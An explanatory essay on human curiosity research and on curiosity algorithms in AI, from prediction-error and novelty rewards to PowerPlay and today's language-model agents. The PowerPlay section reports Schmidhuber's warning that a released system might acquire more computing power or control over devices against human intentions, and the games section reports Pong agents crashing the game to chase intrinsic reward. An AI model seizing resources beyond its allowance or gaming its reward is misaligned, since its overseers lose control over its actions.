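# Human-like curiosity in AI systems, and whether machines would ask the questions people care about

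## What are curiosity and interest in people?

Curiosity is a drive to find something out for its own sake. It is selective. No one knows how many grains of sand lie on a given beach, and hardly anyone wants to know, but people have wondered for centuries why the tide turns. Both questions have answers that someone could in principle find. They differ in interestingness, the property that makes a question or result worth some inquirer's attention. Psychologists have long studied why people find some questions interesting and not others, and computer scientists have tried to build machines that explore without instructions. Both lines of work bear on the practical question of whether an AI system that picked its own subjects of study would ask questions that interest people.

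Interest is close to curiosity, but it lasts longer and is directed at a subject rather than a single missing answer. Someone who hears a trivia question may badly want the answer for ten seconds and then forget about it. Someone with an interest in tides keeps paying attention to the subject, returns to it after interruptions, and finds new questions about it as old ones are answered.

People also want information for reasons that have nothing to do with curiosity. In the standard economic theory, they seek it only to make better decisions, as when a driver checks a tide table before parking on the beach. Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, argue that this theory is incomplete. People also look into matters they like thinking about and avoid those they don't, sometimes even declining a free medical test whose result could guide their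 treatment. Curiosity differs from both motives because a curious person wants to fill a gap in their knowledge whatever the answer is, and whether or not it affects a decision. *The demand for and avoidance of information* cites several studies in which people gave up something of value to learn things of no practical use to them.

### Felt and functional curiosity

The word "curiosity" covers both an experience and a function. Felt curiosity is the conscious experience of wanting to know. Scientific American's *Curiosity Prepares the Brain for Better Learning* mentions earlier work by the neuroscientist Marieke Jepma, who found that curiosity can be unpleasant, and Golman and Loewenstein remark that a puzzle people cannot solve can torment them. Functional curiosity is the behaviour and internal processing involved in seeking an answer, whether or not anyone feels anything. It includes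 registering that something is unknown, turning attention to it, spending effort on it, and stopping once the answer is found.

In people, the feeling of curiosity and curious behaviour normally occur together, so psychologists can ask about the feeling, watch the behaviour and expect the results to agree. In a machine, the two may not occur together. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) shows what researchers can learn from the behaviour alone. The researchers recruited participants online and showed them a user's message to an AI assistant with three possible replies: a direct answer, an ordinary follow-up question, and a follow-up question written to express curiosity. Participants chose the reply they preferred and the one that felt most natural, and reported whether the curious question was helpful or unnecessary, and whether it felt annoying, burdensome, invasive or unsafe. Researchers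 can use such ratings to establish whether curious-looking behaviour serves a conversation well, but not whether the assistant wants to know the answer, and they can learn little from them about the processing that produced the question.

### Three psychological accounts

William James described curiosity in 1890 in terms of "an inconsistency or a gap" in knowledge, and Marvin and Shohamy (2016) trace a line from him through Daniel Berlyne to George Loewenstein. In *Conflict Arousal and Curiosity* (1960), Berlyne asked why organisms explore their surroundings and seek knowledge. He started from properties such as novelty, complexity, surprise and incongruity, which he called "collative" because a person detects them by comparing pieces of information, such as what is in front of her and what she expected. These properties raise arousal, or roughly how alert and excited a person is, and Berlyne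 held that a moderate level works best. Too little novelty bores a person, and too much puts her off. On this view, uncertainty is uncomfortable and exploring relieves the discomfort.

The account explains which objects draw attention better than it explains which questions people ask about them. Someone who looks at a beach for a long time may ask about its slope or its shells but never about how many grains of sand it has.

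Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, also criticised the theories of Berlyne's generation for not explaining why people voluntarily seek curiosity out, as readers of detective stories do, and for not specifying the situations that produce it. The theories also overlooked some of its obvious features: curiosity is intense, it fades quickly, it goes with impulsive behaviour, and the answer often disappoints. Loewenstein proposed that curiosity is a kind of deprivation, which arises when a person perceives a gap in her knowledge or understanding. It works much like hunger. Learning a little increases curiosity, because it raises the level of knowledge a person aspires to faster than it raises the knowledge she has, while learning a lot satisfies it by closing the gap. Someone who has never thought about tides perceives no gap, but once she learns that the moon pulls on the sea,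 she may well ask why most coasts have two high tides a day and not one.

Golman and Loewenstein later formalized this idea. In their model, a person is aware of a finite list of "activated" questions, Q₁ to Qₘ, at any moment, and all other questions are latent. Each activated question Qᵢ has a set of possible answers, a subjective probability for each answer, and an attention weight wᵢ, which depends on the question's importance, its salience and the surprise involved. An information gap is an activated question whose answer the person does not know. The model therefore distinguishes between knowing the answer, knowing that one lacks it, and never having thought of the question. People ordinarily describe both of the last two as "not knowing", but a person can be curious only when she knows that she lacks the answer.

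Their example is a professor who wonders whether to look at her teaching ratings. Several questions are active for her: how many students liked the course, how good a teacher she is, and whether she will get tenure. The ratings answer the first question and change how likely she thinks different answers to the other two are. So an answer can be worth having because it bears on other questions a person is already thinking about. The number of grains of sand on the beach is a latent question for nearly everyone, and even when someone raises it, the answer doesn't bear on anything else they are wondering about.

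The psychologist Paul Silvia treats interest as an emotion. In his theory, interest, like other emotions, begins with appraisals, which are quick and often unconscious evaluations of a situation. To be interested in something, a person must judge that it is new or complex and that she is able to understand it. Most people would find a proof in advanced mathematics new but wouldn't expect to understand it, and the seven times table fails to interest them because they already know it. Because people judge their own ability to understand differently, the same article on ocean currents can absorb an oceanographer and bore her neighbour.

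Silvia's theory is about episodes of interest rather than attachments that last for years, but it offers a plausible reason why such attachments can last. Studying a rich subject turns up new complications and also makes the student better able to understand them. Counting sand takes little understanding and gets no more puzzling as the count goes on, so the same reason doesn't apply to it.

### The trivia experiments

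In 2009 Kang, Hsu and colleagues, including Loewenstein, tested the information-gap theory directly in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*. In the first of three experiments, 19 students at the California Institute of Technology lay in a brain scanner and read 40 trivia questions. For each one, they silently guessed the answer, then rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100%. Then the question appeared again, followed by the correct answer.

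If curiosity follows the gap, it should be low when people have no idea, low when they are sure, and high in between. A convenient measure of uncertainty is P(1 − P), where P is the person's confidence as a fraction. This quantity is zero at P = 0 and P = 1 and greatest at P = 0.5. The ratings followed the predicted hump. After the researchers put each student's ratings on a common scale, in units of that student's standard deviation, the fitted curve was

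curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P),

which peaks at a confidence of about 0.46. For three quarters of the students the estimated peak lay between 0.45 and 0.55.

The scans suggested that a curious brain responds to an answer somewhat as it does to a reward. When a question first appeared, high curiosity was associated with greater activity in the left caudate, a structure deep in the brain that earlier studies had linked to the anticipation of reward. When the answer appeared after a wrong guess, curiosity was associated with activity in regions involved in memory. The evidence is modest because the group was small, the caudate cluster covered only ten voxels (the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain), and the statistical threshold was not corrected for the many locations tested. Kang and colleagues acknowledged that heightened attention could have produced the same caudate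 activity.

They therefore ran two behavioural experiments. In the first, 16 students did the same task outside the scanner, and 12 of them came back 11 to 16 days later and took an unannounced quiz. Among questions they had first guessed wrong, they remembered more of the answers they had been curious about, and the difference between the most and least curious thirds was large (1.11 standard deviations). In the second, students had to give up tokens or time for answers. Ten students had 25 tokens to spend on 50 questions, so buying one answer meant giving up another. Twenty more had to wait between 5 and 25 seconds for each answer and could skip ahead at any time. In both groups, students were more willing to spend tokens or wait when they were more curious, and the relation was significant for 28 of the 30 individuals. A rise of one standard deviation in curiosity went with 3.7 extra seconds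 of waiting. People do not ordinarily give up tokens or time for something merely because it has caught their attention, so this experiment is better evidence than the scans that an answer works as a reward.

The experiments show less about why one question appeals more than another. Uncertainty correlated with curiosity at 0.44, so it accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the ratings. After the researchers controlled for confidence and uncertainty, the remaining curiosity still predicted both caudate activity and spending. Much of the students' curiosity therefore depended on something about the content of the questions. For example, uncertainty is highest when confidence is one half, as it should be for whether the number of grains of sand on a beach is odd or even, but it is hard to imagine anyone spending a token to find out. The students also never had to think of a question,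 because the experimenters wrote them all and picked them to provoke a range of curiosity.

### What people ask

Finding out which questions people ask unprompted requires looking outside the laboratory. *Quriosity* (Ceraolo, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2024) assembles 13,500 questions that people typed for their own purposes, with 4,500 from each of three sources: search engines (Google and Bing), the question-and-answer website Quora, and conversations with ChatGPT and the models behind it. It compares these with 3,000 questions from six standard tests of AI systems, written by people who already knew the answers.

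By the researchers' count, 68% of the natural questions were open-ended, meaning they allowed answers with different meanings, compared with 30% of the test questions. The natural questions were also more often about causes (42% against 23%). Somebody can look up the answer to "How high is Mount Everest", but economists have worked for generations on another of the collection's examples, "What are the causes of economic growth?" Causal questions were most common when people asked other people (59%), less common when they asked AI systems (46%), and least common when they used a search engine (22%).

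Topics also varied with whether people were asking a search engine, an AI system or another person. Health and medicine made up 28% of search queries but under 3% of questions to AI systems, while 45% of questions to AI systems concerned computing. People asked each other mostly about society and business, and about everyday life and personal choices. On this evidence, most of what people ask concerns their health, their work, their tools and one another. The natural and formal sciences account for about 9% of the whole collection, averaged over the three channels.

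Language models classified the questions, and their labels showed reasonable but imperfect agreement with human labels when the researchers checked small samples. The sources had already filtered their questions; the Google set, for example, kept only queries for which a Wikipedia page ranked among the top five results. All the questions are in English, many of those to AI systems probably came from software developers, and people keep some questions off the internet. Ceraolo and colleagues call the whole collection curiosity-driven, but a programmer who asks how to fix an error wants working code, and they note that people often ask with a future action in mind. The collection is better read as a record of what people want to know, for any reason, than as a sample of curiosity in the strict sense.

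The prominence of causes suggests where to look for what was missing from the trivia experiments. *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks* (2026) starts from the observation that people ask about some causes and not others. The researchers used posts on Reddit, a site of topic-based discussion forums, to map what each forum's members already believed about causes and effects, then examined where members' "why" questions fell on that map. The approach treats a question as growing out of beliefs a community already holds, much as the professor's interest in her ratings grew out of her other questions.

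### From people to machines

Discussing the same issues in machines requires a few terms from AI. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can act over many steps, such as searching for papers, running an experiment, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make actions with high rewards more likely. The term "reward" doesn't imply that the system feels pleasure. Programmers commonly tie the reward to success at an outside task, such as winning a game, but they can also add a novelty bonus for options the system has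 not yet explored. Kang and colleagues suggest that human curiosity is the psychological counterpart of this bonus. A research agenda is the set of questions that a person, institution or system chooses to pursue, and the order in which it pursues them.

Reproducing human curiosity in such a system involves separate problems that are easy to confuse because they usually occur together in people. The system needs a drive to seek out information even when no task requires it. A novelty bonus is a simple version of this drive. The system must also direct the drive at particular questions. There are unlimited questions to ask, and an agent that gave equal weight to every unknown would spend its time on matters such as whether a beach has an odd or even number of sand grains. People manage with a short list of active questions and uneven attention, though the trivia results indicate that psychologists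 can only partly explain how that list forms.

A third problem is aiming at questions that matter to people, and a system could solve the other two without solving this one. Suppose an agent compared the grain counts of ten thousand beaches, found regularities that were new to it and that it could understand, and went back for more. It would meet both of Silvia's conditions for interest. It would be persistent and even discriminating, since it would ignore beaches where it could learn nothing. But the conditions are relative to the inquirer, and they don't require an interest in illness, livelihood or other people, the subjects that recur throughout the Quriosity collection. Those subjects may matter only because humans happen to care about them, or some truths may be significant for any inquirer. Which is right is as much a philosophical question as a psychological one.

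## Can curiosity be written as an algorithm?

Computer scientists have been writing curiosity into programs since 1990. Most of their designs use reinforcement learning and add a second reward to the one for success at the task:

rₜ = eₜ + iₜ

Here t is the time step, eₜ is the reward from outside, such as points in a game, and iₜ is the intrinsic reward, which the system computes from its own predictions or learning. The intrinsic reward gives an agent something to learn from when outside rewards are rare. Without it, an agent that wanders at random through a large maze has nothing to learn from until it reaches the one spot that scores, which it may never do. Researchers can also set eₜ to zero and watch what the agent does with the intrinsic reward alone. The main theories of artificial curiosity differ in how they define iₜ.

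### Reward for prediction error

The oldest proposal rewards an agent for wrong predictions. In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections) that predicted what an agent would sense next. The agent's intrinsic reward was proportional to the network's error. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) notes that this design optimistically assumed the network would improve wherever its error was high.

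An example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose an agent can watch any of three screens, each showing a stream of 0s and 1s. One screen always shows 1. Another shows the tosses of a fair coin. The third repeats an eight-symbol pattern, 11010010, which the agent can learn. The agent watches a screen for 100 symbols at a time and guesses each symbol before it appears. The table shows how many guesses it gets wrong in each block of 100. The coin's figure is the long-run average, and the pattern's figures are invented for illustration.

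| Block watched | Constant | Coin | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

An agent that follows prediction error tries each screen twice, then goes to the one where it made the most mistakes. It made 50 on the coin screen, 40 on the pattern screen and none on the constant screen, so it chooses the coin. Its error there will never fall, so it stays forever, although it could have learned the whole pattern in four more blocks on the pattern screen.

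*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a thought experiment in which an agent that earns reward for failing to predict what comes next ends up in front of a television showing white noise. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. The Economist's *A sense of curiosity is helpful for artificial intelligence* gives a more everyday example of a machine that watches traffic and fixates on the colour of each passing car because it almost always guesses the next colour wrong.

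In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) kept prediction error as the reward and tried to remove noise before measuring the error. Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent cannot predict where each leaf will go, but the leaves don't affect it. They therefore wanted the agent to predict only what it can control or what can affect it.

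The method trains two networks together. An inverse model looks at two successive states of the world, sₜ and sₜ₊₁, and guesses which action aₜ the agent took between them. To do this it learns a compact description of each state, φ(s), containing whatever helps identify the action. A forward model then takes φ(sₜ) and aₜ and predicts the next description, φ̂(sₜ₊₁). The intrinsic reward is the squared distance between prediction and outcome,

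iₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²,

where η is a constant that sets the size of the reward. Leaves carry no clue about the agent's actions, so training does not push the network to describe them, and errors about them drop out of the reward.

The filter worked when Pathak and colleagues tested it by replacing 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent still learned its navigation task perfectly, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse. It is less clear whether the filter would help with a coin the agent tosses itself, because the agent's own action causes the unpredictable outcome.

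### Reward for novelty

Another approach rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, without predicting the future. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the bonus can be 1/√n(s), which is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the fourth and 1/10 on the hundredth. This works for a board with a few hundred positions, but in a video game almost every frame is slightly different, so nearly all the counts would be one.

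Burda and colleagues found a cheap substitute for counting, which they call random network distillation. They take a neural network with random connections and freeze it. This target network turns any observation x into a list of numbers, f(x), which have no meaning. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the predictor's error:

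iₜ = ‖f̂(xₜ) − f(xₜ)‖²

The error is small in familiar places and large in new ones, because neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Randomness in the world doesn't increase the error, because the target always gives the same output for the same observation. The target also has a form the predictor can imitate. In ordinary prediction, an error can come from too little experience, a random outcome, or a learner too limited for the problem, and only the first is a good reason to explore further.

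On the three screens, the result depends on what counts as an observation. If it is a single symbol, the agent has soon seen many 0s and 1s, and its novelty bonus fades on every screen. The agent no longer gets stuck watching the coin, but it also loses its reason to watch the pattern before it has learned the order of the symbols. If an observation is the last eight symbols, the coin can produce 256 different ones and the pattern only eight, so the coin stays novel for longer. Novelty measures whether the agent has seen something before, not whether there is anything in it to understand.

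### What curious agents did in games

These methods had their first well-known successes in video games. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It learned to cross more than 30% of the first level, killing or dodging enemies on the way. They suggest it learned to survive because an agent that dies early keeps seeing the same small part of the game, which soon becomes predictable. The agent's progress ended at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump.

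They also used VizDoom, a three-dimensional maze in which the agent earned a single point for finding a vest. Each method was run three times, starting 350 steps from the vest. The agent without the curiosity reward never found it, while the curious agent reached a perfect score in two of the three runs (66%).

Burda and colleagues tested their agents on Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 game in which rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. With the novelty bonus alone, the agents consistently found more than half of the rooms. When the researchers added the game's own points, their best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. To their knowledge, theirs was the first method to beat the average human score without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The agents needed a great deal of practice, and most of the experiments ran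 for nearly two billion frames.

These results are weaker evidence about general curiosity than they may seem. Game designers put points, keys and new scenery along the same path because they want players to keep going. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to collect a key before it can open a door, so searching for new rooms also raises the score. In other games, seeking novelty can fail to raise the score. The Economist reported in 2018 that two curious agents playing Pong learned to rally for so long that they crashed the game. Long rallies earned them more intrinsic reward than winning did.

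Researchers have since used the novelty bonus for other purposes. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), a study of how trained systems lose earlier skills, used random network distillation to help an agent explore Montezuma's Revenge and took most of its settings from Burda and colleagues. Developers have also applied the word "curiosity" to language models, although Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current language-model agents do not meet the older definitions.

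### Information gain and learning progress

Prediction error and novelty are both rough signs that an agent might learn something. Other formulas try to measure the learning itself. In 1995 Schmidhuber and two colleagues made the reward proportional to information gain, the distance between what the agent believes before an observation and what it believes afterwards. If P(h) is the probability the agent gives to a hypothesis h, and P(h|o) is its probability after observation o, the gain in bits is

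G(o) = Σₕ P(h|o) log₂ [P(h|o) / P(h)].

Before looking, the agent can only calculate the expected gain, which is the average of G(o) over the possible observations, weighted by their probability.

Suppose the agent already knows the repeating pattern and turns to a screen that shows either that pattern or the coin, with equal probability. The pattern's next symbol must be 1, and the coin gives a 1 half the time, so the agent should expect a 1 with probability 0.75. Seeing a 1 would raise the probability of the pattern from one half to two thirds, a gain of about 0.08 bits. Seeing a 0 would prove that the screen shows the coin, a gain of one bit. The expected gain is 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.31 bits, so looking is worthwhile. But once the agent is certain that it is watching a fair coin, another toss changes none of its beliefs and the gain is zero, even though it still can't predict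 the result.

Information gain therefore solves the noisy-TV problem in principle, but the agent needs a set of hypotheses and a way to update the probability of each one. These are hard to provide when the observations are camera images or the possible explanations are unknown.

Learning progress asks for less. The agent keeps a record of its mistakes at each activity and rewards itself for the improvement:

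LP = earlier error rate − recent error rate

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a predictor's improvements, and the roboticists Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer later developed the idea into a way for robots to choose their own activities. In the three-screen example, an agent that has watched each screen twice has made no progress on the constant or the coin, but has cut its errors on the pattern by 10. It therefore chooses the pattern, and its errors fall by 15, 15, 8 and 2 over the next four blocks. A seventh block brings no improvement because no errors are left. Staying then earns no more reward, and the agent can try a fourth screen if one is available.

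This is harder than it looks in the table, because a real coin would not produce exactly 50 wrong guesses in every block. The count typically varies by about five in either direction, and the difference between two blocks by about seven, so an agent may mistake a lucky run for learning. Averaging over more blocks makes this mistake less likely but makes the agent slower to notice real progress.

Researchers also disagree about what to do when performance gets worse. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a common version of the formula may be sub-optimal and that the size of the change should count whether performance improves or worsens. One advantage is that if the pattern on the screen suddenly changed, the agent's errors would rise, giving it a reason to stay and find out why. If the agent works from raw error counts, however,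 good and bad luck no longer cancel out, and the coin would appear to offer between five and six errors' worth of "progress" in an average block.

The best-known game results used rewards other than learning progress because learning progress takes too much computation to measure. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible way to measure it was known, and Burda and colleagues made a similar complaint a year later. An agent watching three screens can keep a separate record for each, but in a large game it must first decide which of its millions of observations belong to the same activity.

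### Do people follow learning progress?

Learning progress could also explain why curiosity peaked at middling confidence in the trivia experiments. People learn little from material they already know or can't follow, so a preference for progress would usually look like a preference for moderate difficulty. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes learning progress as a hypothesis that psychologists adopted from artificial intelligence and robotics.

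Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested it by giving people a choice much like the one between the three screens. They analysed data from 382 people who played an online game about four families of monsters. On each turn, players saw a monster from one family, guessed which of two foods it liked and immediately learned if they were right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in a single feature, which determined the food they liked. The next family added an irrelevant feature, and in the hardest learnable family the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth family, the computer chose the food at random, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players chose which family to play on each of the next 250 turns.

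The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 received no goal. Players without a goal spent 33% of their turns on the easiest family and about 23% on the random one. Those preparing for a test spent 37% on the random family, well above the 25% an even split would give. They still learned more overall, with 88 of them mastering all three learnable families, compared with 52 of those without a goal. So people can also get stuck on a noisy TV, and telling them to learn seems to make this more likely.

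To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of each family as a weighted sum,

U = w₁ × PC + w₂ × LP,

where PC is the player's score over the last 15 turns with that family and LP is the difference between the first and second parts of those turns. They estimated the weights separately for each player. The formula with both terms fitted better than either term alone for 71% of the players with a goal and 74% of those without. This is evidence that people keep track of how their performance is changing, in addition to how good it is.

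It is weaker evidence that people generally choose whatever they are improving at. The average normalized weight on learning progress was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, and it varied widely between players, with a standard deviation of about 0.64. Many players must have had negative weights, meaning they tended to leave a family when their score on it was changing.

Ten and colleagues compared players whose choices depended mainly on progress with players who mainly sought out families on which they scored badly. By the end, 64% of the first group had mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the second group, who spent more time on the random one. The researchers grouped players by the choices they had made, so abler players may simply have recognized the random family sooner.

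Two other studies found similar influences. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues), people moved freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. They were more likely to stay when they were making more progress, and both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reported the same two influences in 102 four-year-olds who guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. In all three studies the experimenters supplied the activities, so the results bear on how people divide their time between subjects already in front of them but don't explain how anyone comes to wonder about something new.

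### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's most ambitious theory applies the idea of progress to everything an agent has ever observed. An agent can compress data, or store it in fewer bits, whenever it finds a regularity. Suppose it keeps 800 symbols from each of the three screens. It can replace the record of the constant with the instruction "print 1 eight hundred times." The coin's record takes about 800 bits however long the agent studies it. The pattern's record also takes 800 bits at first, but once the agent spots the repetition, it can store the eight symbols and a short instruction to repeat them a hundred times, and the number of bits this saves is its compression progress.

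In the formal version, h is the agent's complete history of observations and actions, p is its current compression program, and C(p, h) is the number of bits that the program needs for the history. When learning turns program p into p′, the intrinsic reward is

i = C(p, h) − C(p′, h).

Both programs must work on the same history. Otherwise the agent's reward would depend on how much new data had arrived as well as on how much it had learned.

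Schmidhuber uses this to separate beauty from interestingness. For a given observer, the more beautiful of two comparable things is the one with the shorter description. It is interesting only while the description is still getting shorter:

I(D, O) ∝ ∂B(D, O)/∂t

Here D is the data, O is the observer, B is beauty in this sense and I is interestingness. An agent in a dark room can compress its observations almost completely, and one facing white noise can't compress them at all. Both are boring because neither allows further progress in compression. The theory also explains why people get tired of a song they've heard ten times in a row, and why a listener who has studied twelve-tone music may enjoy Schönberg more than one who hasn't.

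Schmidhuber's theory fits science most naturally. It treats a discovery as an unusually large reduction in the length of the description needed for a set of observations. Newton's law of gravity takes a few symbols to write down and shortens the description of a great many falling objects. Einstein's general relativity then compactly explained many observations that didn't fit Newton's law.

A practical difficulty is that no general method can find the shortest program for a given set of data, so how interesting something is depends on the compressor used. The digits of π look random if a program only counts how often each digit occurs, although a short program can generate them all. Two agents with different learning algorithms could therefore disagree about whether π is worth attention, and both would be right under the theory.

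The theory is largely untested as an account of human taste. Schmidhuber's evidence includes two of his drawings and his observation that he grinned while learning to juggle, and he proposed experiments to test whether people enjoy something most when their predictions about it are improving fastest. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021), which applies the framework to computer-generated spaceships, calls it ambitious and influential but claims only that it arguably has explanatory power "at least under certain circumstances".

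### PowerPlay, a system that invents its own problems

The rewards so far favour some experiences over others, but they don't require the agent to state a problem. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes an algorithm that does. It begins with a problem-solving program, s₀, and searches for pairs, each consisting of a new task and a modified solver. At step i it accepts a task Tᵢ and a solver sᵢ only if it can show three things:

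- the old solver, sᵢ₋₁, cannot solve Tᵢ;
- the new solver, sᵢ, can solve Tᵢ;
- the new solver can still solve every earlier task, T₁ to Tᵢ₋₁.

Then it starts again from the improved solver. A task might be to answer 1 if an image contains at least one black pixel, or to steer a robot to a goal. It can also be to solve an old problem with less time or memory, as long as the reduction exceeds some minimum.

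The search favours whichever valid pair it can find and check fastest. At first the tasks may be trivial, such as copying an input to the output. As the solver improves, it can handle many tasks it has never tried, and these no longer count as new. Once its limited memory has no room for separate tricks, the solver must also reuse the same code for several tasks. Schmidhuber expected new tasks to become increasingly hard to find, much as adults find fewer novel things to learn than babies do. He reported that in early experiments neural networks kept adding self-invented problems to their repertoire and sometimes found faster solutions to old ones.

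PowerPlay automates much of the activity missing from the trivia and monster experiments, where someone else had written the questions. But it favors questions whose answers are quick to find and check. Schmidhuber lists this among its drawbacks, because a long run of easy tasks can delay a hard one that would have been worth more later. People usually choose problems differently. Economists, for example, took up the causes of growth for reasons other than how quickly they could find and check an answer.

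Schmidhuber suggested that people could steer the system by occasionally inserting their own tasks, which would make some later inventions easier to find than others. He also advised against releasing a general version on the internet, where it might acquire more computing power or control over physical devices, and warned that this kind of curiosity "may conflict with human intentions on occasion".

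### What the formulas leave out

Brenden Lake, a New York University researcher who builds computational models of human thinking, was impressed that the Mario agent could get through the level without using the score, but he called its drive "a very egocentric form of curiosity" (Knight, 2017, *Curiosity May Be Vital for Truly Smart AI*). He said the agent was curious only about features of the world that related to its own actions, whereas people also want to learn about things that have little connection to what they do.

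The criticism applies to how Pathak and colleagues handled noise. They removed whatever the agent could neither influence nor be affected by, and argued that the agent had no incentive to know about such things. This filter removes leaves moving in a breeze, but it would also remove the phases of the moon, which people have followed for thousands of years.

Schmidhuber's 2008 theory in effect answers Lake's remark, though it came nine years earlier. An agent can make compression progress on any regularities it observes, whether or not its actions affect them, including those in a distant planet's orbit, a proof or a piece of music. On this view, artists and scientists already work for the same intrinsic reward, and both beauty and scientific interest come down to compression and progress in compression. If he is right, an agent with a good enough compressor could be curious about far more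 than itself.

Compression progress doesn't account for why one subject should matter more than another. It gives an agent the same reward for saving 1,000 bits on its records of sand-grain counts as on its records of a disease outbreak. Prediction error, novelty, information gain and learning progress have the same gap. They all compare the agent's experience with the state of its own model, and none has a term for what anyone could do with the knowledge.

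In Golman and Loewenstein's model of human curiosity, the attention a question receives depends partly on its importance to the person asking. A programmer could multiply any of the intrinsic rewards by a similar weight, but would then have to say where the weights come from. Schmidhuber deliberately left such considerations out so that he could study the reward for learning on its own. He excluded, for example, the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day and the appeal of a song that reminds someone of a first kiss.

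For most of these systems the omission did little harm, because curiosity served a goal that people had already chosen. Schmidhuber writes that the real goal of many such systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he assumes that a better understanding of the past can only help. In the formula at the start, the outside reward eₜ represents that goal. When an agent chooses its own subjects and eₜ is zero, its designers still influence what it studies through the data, the learning algorithm and the starting tasks, but the reward no longer favours questions that people want answered.

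## Are today's AI agents curious?

Most language-model agents have none of the intrinsic rewards described in the previous section, but they can still look curious. They open files nobody mentioned, try things out and remark that a result is surprising. In 2026, two research groups came to very different views of this behaviour. Amayuelas and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that current agents only vary their guesses and do not investigate. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) left agents alone on a simulated island and watched them run experiments, invent games and learn from both.

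### Sampling and investigating

While someone is using a language model, its numerical connections stay fixed, so the same text always leads it to the same probabilities for the next word. Developers have several ways of getting more varied output. They can raise the "temperature", a setting that makes unlikely words more common, or have the model write many answers and keep the best one. They can also give it extra documents to read. Amayuelas and colleagues point out that these techniques change how a program draws on the model, or what the model reads, but leave the model itself as it was. They would call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions, or "commitments", and would add a fifth for agents that work without an assigned subject:

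- **Predict the environment.** The agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions. Uncertainty about its own next sentence doesn't count.
- **Update from interaction.** Its predictions improve during the task because of what it has just observed, and not only because of what it learned in training or looked up.
- **Act to learn.** It picks actions partly for how much it expects them to improve its predictions. Learning progress is one way to measure this.
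- **Retain the improvement.** It can still use what it learned once the original observations have dropped out of the text it is reading.
- **Choose what to investigate.** It decides for itself what is worth predicting.

The first commitment excludes some methods with "curiosity" in their names. One gives a model a bonus for responses that the model rates as improbable. The model can earn that bonus by phrasing things unusually, without checking anything in the world.

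Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of two agents studying a new material. One generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds each failure to its notes. The other keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every experiment it could run, and runs the one it expects to learn the most from. Suppose it is considering whether the material is a metal or a semiconductor. Weighing a sample probably wouldn't settle the question, but measuring its electrical resistance while heating it would help, because a metal's resistance rises with temperature and a semiconductor's usually falls. The second agent runs that experiment, revises its hypotheses and uses them to choose the next one.

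Present technology can meet the first four commitments. Amayuelas and colleagues credit a system called WorldLLM with all four. It keeps written hypotheses about how a simulated environment responds, revises them as results come in, and chooses actions by intrinsic reward alone. Prediction error worked better as its reward than learning progress, which was hard to estimate. Amayuelas and colleagues know of no system that fully meets the fifth commitment.

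### Does learning within the context window count?

Language models arguably do learn while they work. Everything an agent sees goes into its context window, the text the model can take into account at once, and the model's predictions change accordingly. After a command fails five times, the model will predict that it will fail again, although none of the model's connections has changed. Some researchers describe this as an implicit form of the belief updating that information gain measures.

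Amayuelas and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that learning in context can satisfy the first two commitments, but argue that it doesn't by itself satisfy the next two. The agent's predictions improve as a by-product of pursuing its task, and it doesn't choose actions to improve them. The improvement also disappears when the observations drop out of the context window.

The point about choosing actions seems right. A driver who learns the streets on the way to work isn't exploring the city. The requirement to retain what is learned is harder to defend as part of curiosity. A person with severe amnesia can badly want to know what is behind a door, even if she will forget the answer by evening. But she can't easily have an interest in the usual sense, because she would not remember the subject well enough to return to it with new questions. Retention is better understood as a condition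 for interest, and for any research that builds on earlier results.

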